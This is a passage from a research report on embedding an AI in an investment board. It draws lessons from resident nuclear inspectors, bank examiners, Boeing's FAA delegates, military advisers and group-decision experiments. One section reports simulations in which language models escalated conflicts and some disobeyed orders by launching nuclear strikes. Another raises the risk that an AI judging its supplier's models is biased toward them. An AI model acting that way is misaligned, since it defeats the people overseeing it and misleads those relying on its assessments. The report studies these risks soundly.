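An industry can also capture an agency through the information it supplies, even if it hides nothing. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter what goes into an agency's files. Companies therefore have an incentive to send too much, and the volume hinders the agency's work.

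Inspectors who work inside a firm are probably most exposed to cultural capture, a term Kwak used in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). An industry that captures its regulators this way gets friendly policies through social relationships and status, not through bribes or better factual arguments. Kwak admitted in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that this is hard to prove, because any regulatory decision has several possible causes.

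Regulatory capture is much easier to allege than to show. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call the weak evidence for it an open secret in the field. The standard in their book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, is that anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, that the industry intended this, and that it did something that could plausibly have caused the shift.

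An inspector who slowly came to trust the engineers around him would lose his independence, but he might not count as captured by this standard, since it could happen without anyone at the plant trying to win him over. The same could happen to the fund's nine board members, who might come to think like their AI without anyone, including the AI, having planned it.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

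The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices. According to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 audit by the investigative arm of Congress, these visiting inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, much of it reading records. The NRC compared five arrangements, from keeping the existing visits to stationing an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day, and chose a full-time "resident inspector" at each plant.

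Congress worried that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity. Callan (1997) recounts in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* that the NRC responded by choosing experienced people, keeping them in frequent contact with regional supervisors, and aiming for at least two at every operating plant. It also limited how long an inspector could stay, and has changed that limit five times since.

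| Year | Longest normal stay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear that inspectors would lose objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving costs made inspectors hard to recruit and keep |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO advised against forced moves |
| 1988 | 5 years | The NRC wanted objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| 1997 | 7 years | Fewer moves would save money |
| 2025 | 10 years | The NRC struggled to fill vacancies |

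Both increases since 1988 came from budgets and staffing. Neither followed a discovery that inspectors stay objective for longer than people had thought.

GAO's auditors concluded in 1983 that inspectors losing their objectivity had not been a significant problem, and that forcing them to move would do harm. A move cost an inspector about $7,700 on average, and many might resign. Resident inspectors also said they needed one or two years to learn a plant. At that rate, an inspector with a three-year limit could spend up to two-thirds of his stay learning the plant, compared with at most a fifth under a ten-year limit. Some told GAO that after a couple of years, the isolated faults they had noticed early on began to form patterns that pointed to deeper problems.

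The audit is better evidence about the cost of moving inspectors than about their objectivity. GAO did not choose the 21 resident inspectors it interviewed at random, and they had an obvious interest in not being moved. It also acknowledged that the NRC had only limited ways to test objectivity. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without forcing them to move, and its regulator knew of no case of lost objectivity, but a regulator that has itself grown too close to the industry may be a poor judge of that.

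The five-year limit may not have mattered much in practice, because many inspectors left their plants before they had learned much, let alone grown too friendly. In November 1997, according to Callan's figures, residents had been at their current plants for 1.4 years on average, and senior residents for 2.1. If everyone had stayed the full five years, the average would have been about 2.5. In the year before, 22% of residents had left the programme, twice the share of three years earlier.

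### What the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw

In March 2002 the operator of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The NRC later estimated that the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

GAO found in 2004 that the plant's two resident inspectors had known about the warning signs. After a repair in 1999, the reactor's cooling system still leaked 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute from unknown places, compared with about 0.06 in earlier years. Workers had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but cleaned acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. In 2000 a company official reportedly showed one of the inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them,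 but told investigators he wouldn't have thought them important at the time. Both inspectors said they would have expected the company to clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company's records wrongly indicated that it had.

It is hard to say whether this was a loss of independence. Under NRC guidance from the 1980s, supervisors should treat it as a warning sign when an inspector relies on what the operator says without checking, and the Davis-Besse inspectors did this. But GAO found that they didn't know what rust on a reactor lid meant, and an inspector who doesn't know that will behave the same way as one who has become too trusting. Officials elsewhere in the NRC also trusted the company, which they regarded as a good performer that would fix its own problems.

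GAO also found that the regional office sent no extra inspectors after the resident inspectors told it about conditions at the plant. Nobody passed the signs on to a specialist who might have understood them, because nobody thought they were important. The leak was well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, and from 2000 the NRC's new rules kept minor matters out of inspection reports.

So posting inspectors at Davis-Besse did get the NRC information that visitors might have missed, but the NRC wasted it. Replacing the two inspectors sooner would have helped only if the new ones had known more about acid corrosion. The weakness was also slow to go away. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) reports a survey of resident inspectors in which only 52% felt that they got timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions.

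Inspectors posted on site can still miss a fault. In 2020, a backup water system leaked at Diablo Canyon in California. The NRC's inspector general published its investigation as *The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022). According to Bloomberg Law's *NRC Failed in Nuke Plant Inspection, Internal Watchdog Says* (2022), inspectors had not examined the area of the leak, although their reports recorded a "complete walkdown". The NRC disputed the findings, replying that insulation had hidden the corrosion and that the leak had neither compromised safety nor caused the shutdown.

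### Longer stays and fewer visitors

The NRC's present ten-year limit on inspectors' postings dates from September 2025. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, says the limit was set because posts were hard to fill, and Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, adds that having to move every seven years makes the job harder to fill. NRC staff argued that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had criticised the agency for inconsistent guidance on the old limit, saying the inconsistency could damage public confidence. It did not report that longer stays had made inspectors less objective.

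Those other safeguards are fairly extensive. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) provides for two residents at most plants and three at plants with three reactors. A promotion doesn't restart the ten years, and an inspector who leaves should normally spend at least four years elsewhere before returning. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires residents to inspect another site for at least a week each year. Their managers should watch them at work once a year and record an opinion of their objectivity. The NRC (2022) also discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees.

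The week at another site may help resident inspectors judge their own plant. One resident inspector told GAO in 1983 that it is hard to know whether a plant is clean enough without seeing others. But the NRC rated its own performance on this safeguard red for 2025 because a government shutdown had interfered with it.

The agency has also reduced the number of outsiders who look at a plant. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), recent and proposed changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%. Residents will take over some of the work of visiting regional teams. The NRC justifies the changes by citing 25 years of safe operation and inspections that rarely found anything. That may be right, but oversight of each plant will now depend more on two residents who may stay for ten years.

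The Commission has asked its staff to assess later how the longer limit affects recruitment and retention. It could also learn about objectivity by comparing inspectors' first-year reports with their predecessors' last-year reports. The stays are too long if newcomers keep finding old faults that their predecessors had stopped mentioning. If the most serious findings come from inspectors in their sixth or seventh year, the old limits were making people leave before they could fully use what they had learned.

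### Examiners inside banks

American bank examiners have also worked full-time inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim interviewed its staff and concluded that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him that capture had set in within weeks of starting the job.

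Beim blamed the New York Fed's own culture for much of this. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened warnings before they reached anyone who could act on them. He recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to disagree. Rotation wouldn't have solved that problem, because an examiner who moved to another bank would still have reported to the same superiors.

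The report is candid, but it rests on interviews at a single institution after a disaster, when people were looking for an explanation. It can't separate the effect of sitting inside a bank from the effect of working for a timid agency. The New York Fed later hired more specialists to work inside the banks, so it evidently didn't conclude that its examiners should leave.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, got different advice from a team of foreign and former supervisors, including members from Australia, Canada and Singapore. It published their review in 2013. They wanted examiners to rotate more and suggested that the agency consider moving them out of the banks' offices. In 2014 the agency responded with plans to make rotation more formal and move some examiners to its own premises. Canadian and Australian banks, whose supervisors mostly visited,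 had come through the crisis better than American ones. This gave the advice some weight, but the three banking systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

Rotating examiners ends the friendships each one forms at a firm, but the replacement still works inside it and can form new ones. Moving examiners out of the firm's offices reduces everyday contact for all of them, but they also overhear less. How much they lose depends on what they inspect. Someone has to be at a nuclear plant to notice rust, whereas most of a bank's risks are in its records and models, which examiners can read from another building.

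Moving examiners out of the bank wouldn't entirely remove bankers' influence on them, because the two groups have similar training and belong to the same "financial class". A commentary in The Conversation argues that supervisors need a close relationship with bankers to match their expertise, and that some cultural capture, in which supervisors come to share bankers' outlook, is almost unavoidable.

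### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor.

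The US House transportation committee published the results of its inquiry in 2020. Boeing had learned in 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, which would have been catastrophic in flight. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

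Some of the failure was inside the FAA, where the committee found that managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on other safety questions. Part of the inquiry comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Boeing clearly aimed to avoid costly extra training for pilots and kept information from the regulator to do so. But deceiving a regulator isn't quite the same as capturing it, since the FAA can't have decided to overlook a test it never heard about.

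The crashes show what can go wrong when delegates depend on the company for their careers and the agency can't check enough of their work. They don't prove that delegation always fails, since the FAA had delegated work this way for decades while flying became much safer. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who does this work and banned manufacturers from interfering with the delegates.

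### Which way the comparisons run

Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks work inside the firms they oversee. Embedding an AI does the reverse, because the AI joins the board that is supposed to oversee it. The nine members might grow as used to the AI as a resident inspector does to a plant's engineers, but they wouldn't get the inspector's main advantage, which is seeing how the work is really done. They would see the AI in their meetings but wouldn't learn how its supplier trained it or which tests it had failed. The closest equivalent to a resident inspector would be an analyst the fund posted at the supplier's offices.

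Boeing's employees are a better comparison for an AI that helps to judge other AI. Suppose the fund is deciding how to vote its shares and asks its AI whether a new model from the AI's own supplier is safe. The AI has no career to protect, but the supplier chose its training and may have unintentionally made it too favourable to the supplier's products. If nobody on the fund's staff can check the answer, the fund is in much the same position as the FAA. The AI may still be useful for finding faults, since it is usually easier to confirm a fault than to confirm that a model is safe.

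Most of the evidence on inspectors posted inside firms comes from inquiries into failures. When a resident inspector notices a leak and the operator fixes it, no committee writes a report about it. The record therefore probably understates how often posting inspectors inside works. It also lacks comparisons between similar plants or banks with and without resident inspectors.

These cases give some idea of when it is worth posting inspectors inside a firm. There has to be something to see on site that the records leave out, which is truer of a power plant than of a bank. The inspectors need to recognise what they see or have specialists who will look at it for them, and neither was true at Davis-Besse. Their careers should depend on the regulator, as they do for NRC inspectors but did not for Boeing's employees. The regulator also has to want bad news, or inspectors will learn not to report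 it.

The case for rotating inspectors is weaker than its popularity suggests. The comparison of co-opted and other directors gives some reason to worry about long relationships, but no audit of the NRC has shown that inspectors become lenient after any particular number of years, and rotation fairly clearly loses knowledge. Regular work at other sites gives inspectors something to compare their own plant with and loses much less of that knowledge. Basing inspectors away from the plant doesn't fully protect their independence either. One of the inspectors the NRC punished for compromising his objectivity had taken free tickets from a utility employee, and he worked from a regional office.

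If the fund did post analysts at its AI supplier, it should send at least two, pay them itself, and have them spend part of each year testing a competitor's system. It should also ask them to report small oddities to an outside specialist, even if they break no rule. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the leak that mattered never exceeded a quarter of the legal limit after the 1999 repair.

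## How much did military advisers posted with foreign armies manage to steer?

Unlike inspectors in a firm, who are there to watch, military advisers join a foreign army to change it, usually without any power to give orders. In Iraq, the US Army posted teams of about ten officers with Iraqi divisions, brigades and battalions, and each American worked alongside an Iraqi counterpart.

The patron, the country that sends the advisers, wants a capable ally without having to send a large army. Metz points out in *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2022/23) that once an army has enough money and weapons, how well it fights depends largely on its leaders' decisions, such as whom they promote and whether they make soldiers turn up for training. Advisers can try to influence those decisions by teaching, or by persuading through argument, example, favours and friendship. They can also make aid conditional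 on reform, or take command themselves. A patron could set conditions without posting anyone with the troops, but it would then need another way to find out whether the ally had met them.

### Why an ally ignores good advice

Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, explains the difficulty using the economics of delegation, in which the patron (the principal) and the ally (the agent) want different things. Countries as well governed as Switzerland or Canada seldom need American military aid. In the countries that get it, the ruler often has more to fear from his own generals than from a foreign enemy. He therefore promotes loyal officers over able ones, sets up rival commands and discourages officers from talking to each other. The United States wants him to build a strong, independent, professional army, but such an army could overthrow him. Biddle found that the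 more often a country voted with the United States at the United Nations, the less likely it was to receive this kind of aid.

The patron also has trouble seeing how its aid is used. Advising is meant to keep the number of Americans small, so few are there to notice when equipment ends up on the black market or a place on a training course goes to a general's friend. Tying aid to results doesn't solve this, because an army can lose a battle for many reasons besides its leaders' neglect.

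Conditions on aid are hard to enforce because the threat to withdraw support and the promise to provide it undermine each other. If Washington loudly threatens to abandon an ally, the ally may doubt that the Americans would rescue it if reform provoked a coup. If Washington calls the ally vital to American security, the ally can expect aid to continue whatever it does. Some allies can also turn to another patron, as Iraq could to Iran.

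Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2018), in *Small Footprint, Small Payoff*, conclude that this kind of aid improves an ally's army modestly at best, and only when the United States monitors closely and attaches conditions, which it rarely does. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast *Does Building Partner Military Capacity Work* (2026), Biddle and Matt Cancian discuss two successes, the South Korean army during the Korean War and the Kurdish Peshmerga in the fight against Islamic State. Both forces faced an enemy attacking their own territory, which probably brought their aims much closer to Washington's than is usual.

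### Friendship and threats in Iraq

Between 2003 and 2011 the United States spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces. In June 2014 an Iraqi division collapsed, and a few hundred Islamic State fighters in pickup trucks took Mosul. To learn how the advisers had tried to influence Iraqi leaders, Metz reviewed 317 oral histories by former embedded advisers and conducted more than 100 interviews, some with retired Iraqi generals. Nearly all the advisers had relied on teaching and persuasion, even though their counterparts routinely ignored them.

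General George Casey, who led the coalition forces before the American troop surge of 2007, met Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki three times a week. He argued that a professional army would protect Maliki better than a loyal one, and he tried to make Iraqi leaders believe that his suggestions were their own. Maliki continued to favour loyalists and to send orders to units without going through their commanders.

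General David Petraeus began with persuasion too, but used threats when it failed. When an earlier prime minister, Iyad Allawi, wanted personal control of Iraq's special forces, Petraeus told him the forces would lose American support, and Allawi gave up the idea. In 2007 Petraeus refused to re-equip brigades of police commandos until the government replaced commanders he considered corrupt or incompetent, and the government removed many of the worst. His successors went back to persuasion, with little success.

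Metz blames the US Army's own interests. An adviser who carries out a threat interrupts the training schedule and may produce bad headlines, which may lead politicians to interfere, while friendly relations look like progress. One adviser recalled reporting that Shia militias completely dominated the local Iraqi forces and sponsored attacks, then rating those forces green because they met the official criteria.

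Biddle and colleagues think instead that American advisers so rarely set conditions because the United States usually lacked the information and credibility to enforce them, and that Petraeus had both in 2007 because of the surge. Metz replies that advisers saw the misconduct clearly in every year of the war, and that Petraeus had already made his threat to Allawi before the surge. She has strong evidence that advisers could see the misconduct, since so many of them complained about it, but weaker evidence that threats would have worked more widely. That evidence rests largely on the successes of one general, who described them to her himself, though Iraqi officials backed up his account of the special forces.

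Persuasion wasn't tested fairly either, because many advisers had only eight days of training for the job and left Iraq after about nine months, before they could form the friendships the method depended on. But Casey had much longer and saw Maliki constantly, and he failed too. By working inside the Iraqi army, the Americans learned what was wrong with it but gained little power to fix it.

Other wars also suggest that conditions matter more than closeness. *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (Ladwig, 2016) found that strict conditions on aid were crucial in getting El Salvador's government to comply with American demands during its civil war. Ladwig's book *The Forgotten Front* compares this approach with inducement, in which the patron gives aid and strong public support first and hopes for cooperation. According to a review by NDU Press (2018), governments almost always complied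 when aid had conditions and never when they received only inducements.

One reviewer for ISSF found this conclusion fairly obvious and its policy lessons unclear. The near-perfect record is also somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because officials may attach conditions mainly to demands they expect the ally to accept, and an ally that complies can still lose the war.

### The Afghan army without its advisers

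In August 2021 the Taliban captured 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days. The United States had spent 20 years and nearly $90 billion on the Afghan forces meant to stop them. Congress asked the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the official auditor of the American effort, to explain why they failed. Its report, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), describes an army that had never learned to work without American help.

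American troops had to win battles now and train Afghans to win them later, and the two jobs conflicted. Because the Americans fought better, they often led missions themselves or supplied the air support, medical evacuation, logistics and intelligence. This won battles but deprived the Afghans of practice.

Attempts to prevent corruption made the dependence worse. American-funded contractors controlled the computer system that tracked supplies, partly because US officials feared theft. Former Afghan officials told SIGAR that they had almost no way to find out what was in their own depots once the contractors left in 2021.

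Better equipment had a similar effect. Afghan mechanics could do most of the maintenance on their old Soviet-designed helicopters, and in 2017 the coalition's air advisers expected them to manage all of it by 2019. But the United States was already replacing these helicopters with American Black Hawks, partly to protest Russia's annexation of Crimea and partly because Russian spare parts were lacking. The change delayed the air force's expected self-sufficiency until at least 2030. General Sami Sadat, a former Afghan commander, told SIGAR that 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded within months of the contractors' departure.

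The help began to disappear after February 2020, when the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the agreement. The loss of help also hurt the commandos, Afghanistan's best soldiers. American advisers had helped plan their missions and made sure they got time to rest and repair their equipment. As the advisers withdrew, they could no longer protect the commandos from overuse.

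President Ashraf Ghani apparently didn't know how much his army relied on the Americans. A senior official close to him said that when the armed forces reported carrying out 95% of their operations independently, Ghani assumed they also handled their own supplies and reconnaissance. The figure meant only that Afghans led the fighting. American assessments could be just as misleading, since the highest rating any Afghan unit received during the handover of security was "independent with advisors".

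Within nine months of the coalition ending its combat mission in 2014, the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz and an Afghan army corps collapsed, a warning that everyone saw. The United States sent special forces and aircraft to recover the lost ground. One expert on Afghanistan told SIGAR that such rescues led President Ghani to believe the Americans would always step in.

SIGAR can't say how much of the collapse came from dependence alone. It lists 14 causes, including corruption, Ghani's habit of appointing loyalists, and soldiers' despair after the agreement with the Taliban. The Pentagon and the State Department refused SIGAR access to their staff, so its account relies heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reason to blame Washington. The Pentagon also disputed some of the conclusions. The dependence is much better established, because American commanders and the Pentagon's own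 reports had described it for years before the collapse.

The Afghan government's dependence on the United States did not make it obedient. Its air force needed American contractors to keep flying, but the Americans couldn't stop President Ghani from replacing capable commanders with loyal ones.

### What an AI could change from inside

An AI embedded in the investment board would be in the position of a military adviser, and the board would be in the position of the host army. The advisers' record therefore bears on how far an AI could change an institution and whether the institution could resist the AI or manage without it.

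The record is fairly reassuring about whether leaders can resist their advisers. The Americans in Iraq had daily access to their counterparts, and many worked hard to befriend them, but they still couldn't talk Iraqi leaders out of what those leaders wanted. But Maliki rejected advice because he thought following it might get him removed or killed. The fund's nine members will seldom have such a strong reason to reject an AI's view on thirty-year bonds, and on many questions they may have no view of their own.

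The United States changed Afghan forces more through equipment and procedures than through advice. The forces came to resemble the American military because the United States supplied their aircraft, organised their units and ran their records, whether or not Afghan generals thought this was wise. Similarly, a board could reject half of an AI's recommendations and still reorganise its papers, data and staff around the AI, so counting rejected recommendations would miss this influence.

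An AI can't threaten to withhold aid, but its supplier can set conditions on its use, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. If Ladwig is right about conditions, the supplier's terms could influence the board more than anything the AI said in a meeting.

The fund could easily repeat Ghani's mistake about the 95%. Its analysts might sign every risk paper and honestly report that they lead the work, while the AI collects the data, builds the model and writes the first draft. To learn how dependent the fund is on the AI, the board would have to ask which of those steps the analysts could still do themselves.

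### How close should an analyst stand?

American intelligence officials worried that influence would run the other way, and that advisers who worked too closely with decision-makers would start telling them what they wanted to hear. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* describes how two Yale professors disagreed about this when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was new.

Sherman Kent, a historian, managed research analysts during the Second World War. Afterwards the State Department scattered them among its regional policy offices, where they worked directly for the officials they advised, and Kent resigned. His 1949 book on strategic intelligence argued that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to learn what they need, but not so close that they lose objectivity. He admitted that too much distance was the greater danger, but still opposed merging the two groups. He thought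 good management could stop officials from giving analysts trivial work, but he saw no cure for the pressure to reach the conclusions a boss wanted. He therefore recommended a separate organisation for analysts, with constant efforts to keep in touch with policymakers.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the Latin American branch at the CIA and its predecessor, reviewed the book and disliked its whole idea of an analyst's job. He thought analysts were too concerned with predicting events, as though nobody could change them. In his view, an analyst should identify what would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power in France, and how outsiders could affect it, rather than try to name the month. That meant considering what the United States might do, which analysts of the time treated as a domestic subject outside their work. Kendall also wanted analysts to inform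 politically responsible leaders directly, instead of serving as research assistants to officials who planned policy.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* presents Kent and Kendall as opposite sides of the postwar argument about intelligence, although Davis found too little evidence that they ever really debated. Neither had systematic evidence for his view, and Kendall had only about a year's experience of intelligence analysis. Even after a long career at the CIA, Kent hadn't settled the question for himself. Colleagues remembered him telling analysts not to get too close to powerful officials, but in lecture notes from the 1970s he argued that warnings often failed because analysts and officials differed too much in their priorities and outlook.

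For an embedded AI, Kent's worry is the risk of pandering described earlier. Kendall's criticism is mostly about which questions to ask. Asking whether the water company will cut its dividend gets the fund a forecast, but asking what would cause a cut, and which of those causes a large shareholder could influence, gets it an answer it can act on. The AI would need to know what the fund is able and willing to do, but the board could put that in a written question. The fund could therefore follow much of Kendall's advice while keeping the distance Kent wanted.

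### AI agents on a commander's staff

A military staff collects information, drafts plans and gives the commander options. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the American staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow. Its large, centralised headquarters are also vulnerable to an enemy such as China, which plans to attack American decision networks with missiles, electronic jamming and cyberattacks.

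They propose smaller staffs with AI agents that combine intelligence reports, assess threats and recommend actions, so that decisions take minutes instead of days. They compared three designs and judged the "Adaptive model" the most effective and resilient. Human officers would still check the recommendations and take control if the networks failed. The Pentagon's AI office supported the report, and Strohmeyer works for the AI company Scale AI, so neither is neutral on whether armies need more AI.

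In *AI Is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (The Conversation, 2025), Jensen says such staffs would need stress tests to show whether they could survive cyber and electronic attack. Officers would also have to learn how AI agents work and how to build them. Otherwise, he expects the military to keep adding people as its problems grow more complex.

The weakest part of the plan is its assumption that people will take over when the network fails. A staff becomes smaller by giving work to AI, so its remaining officers would have more to take over and less practice at doing it, and they would have to do it during an attack. Afghan forces faced much the same problem when American help disappeared during a Taliban offensive. The organisers of the stress tests could find out how serious the problem is by switching off the AI without warning halfway through an exercise and comparing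 the small staff's decisions with those of a traditional one. If the small staff did much worse, the army would have to keep more officers or make them practise without AI more often.

Other critics doubt the AI's judgement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models acted as national leaders or military decision-makers. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tested tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning didn't prevent this. Those models are now several generations old, and they were making decisions for a country instead of advising a staff of trained officers. The results are therefore weak evidence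 of how current models would behave, though they are a good reason to run the same tests again.

Even if better judgement made current models safe, rival countries would find it hard to prove this to each other. During the Cold War, inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show whether a military AI is likely to do something harmful.

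Another objection is that the commander may be in charge in name only. Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders will become agents of advanced AI systems, carrying out plans they can't understand. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, would make this more likely. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney argues that a human reviewer achieves little without the time, expertise and institutional support to challenge the system. Time may be the hardest of these to provide for a staff that makes decisions in minutes. Sidney also wants agencies to name the people who can override or suspend an AI before they start using it.

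Governments have so far promised human control only in general terms. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Such an agreement could also require very little, since an officer who approves an AI's plan after ten seconds is involved in the decision.

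## Do people still decide for themselves when an AI advises them?

When an officer or a board member approves an AI's recommendation, the record doesn't show whether she weighed it or just went along. Researchers can tell the difference in experiments by noting what people choose before they see any advice, or by comparing them with similar people who get none.

People make other errors besides automation bias. Some show algorithm aversion, rejecting advice from a machine that is more reliable than they are. Others adhere selectively, following advice that suits what they already believe and ignoring the rest.

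### Officials and single decisions

*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers were selective in following recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed the AI when it agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining its recommendations made no difference to their trust. This helps when officers with sound instincts reject some of the system's mistakes, but it also means the system can't correct the officers' mistakes, and nobody objects when both make the same one.

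Selective adherence does more harm when the belief behind it is a stereotype. In earlier experiments, people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But with both sources, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

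Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on national security, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then heard from an AI or a human analyst, whose answer was right or wrong at random. They could then change their own answer, and did so 23% of the time.

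People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those in the middle and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects the overconfidence.

The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. Very few participants scored near the top of the scale. The average score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86. Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. The low switching rate among the most knowledgeable participants could reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

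Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points, while making the aircraft harder to identify raised it by 3.5 points. This slightly supports Sahoo's suspicion that people defer most where they are least able to check. However, the participants were members of the public doing a job that junior military staff would do, and a ten-second decision about an aircraft is very different from a nine-person debate about how much risk a savings fund should take.

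### An AI that joins a group's discussion

Groups often decide badly even when their members together know enough to decide well, because they keep discussing what everyone already knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could help. They put 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a university post.

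Each candidate had ten attributes. All three group members could see the same four, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 read the text chat. After each new message it scored three possible actions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and making the case for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It acted only if a score was above 70. Its only information about the candidates came from what members typed.

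Without the AI, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 (57%), whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few groups. The data are consistent with anything from a 15% increase to a sixfold increase in the odds of success.

Some of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better use of information. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Groups whose members had private AIs brought up 1.9 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, hardly more than the 1.7 in groups without AI. Yet they did just as well as groups with a shared AI, which brought up 2.3. An AI that mainly helps people agree will do harm when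 they agree on the wrong thing, so it matters how often each kind of group agreed on a bad candidate.

The trial is also relevant to where an institution should put an AI. The AI in the trial heard the whole discussion but had none of the papers, whereas an outside adviser gets the facts but doesn't hear the discussion. It couldn't have given the groups the answer, so whatever they gained came from their own knowledge and votes. The investment board could use one AI of each kind. The first would read the papers and answer written questions from outside, and the second would sit in the meeting without the papers and point out when a member hasn't spoken. The second AI would have to be embedded, because it couldn't do that job by answering questions sent in advance.

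Córdova and colleagues tested their three actions together, so the trial can't show how much arguing against the group contributed. An AI might be good at this. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that people assigned to play devil's advocate struggle to argue for things they don't believe. It also describes an earlier trial in which an AI challenged groups' conclusions about risk. The groups examined the information more carefully, and under some conditions they made better decisions.

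Junior members of a group find it harder to dissent. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and asked them to make decisions such as whom to promote. In one arrangement, the AI raised its own objections to the majority view every eight messages. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own.

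The AI's own objections made the discussion more flexible and the participants more satisfied. When the AI passed on juniors' objections, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the design was meant to protect them. Perhaps they were discouraged to see colleagues dismiss their opinions because they seemed to come from a machine. These results concern how people felt, and don't show that any group chose better. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior was glad not to be alone in disagreeing, while another thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

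### AI in the boardroom

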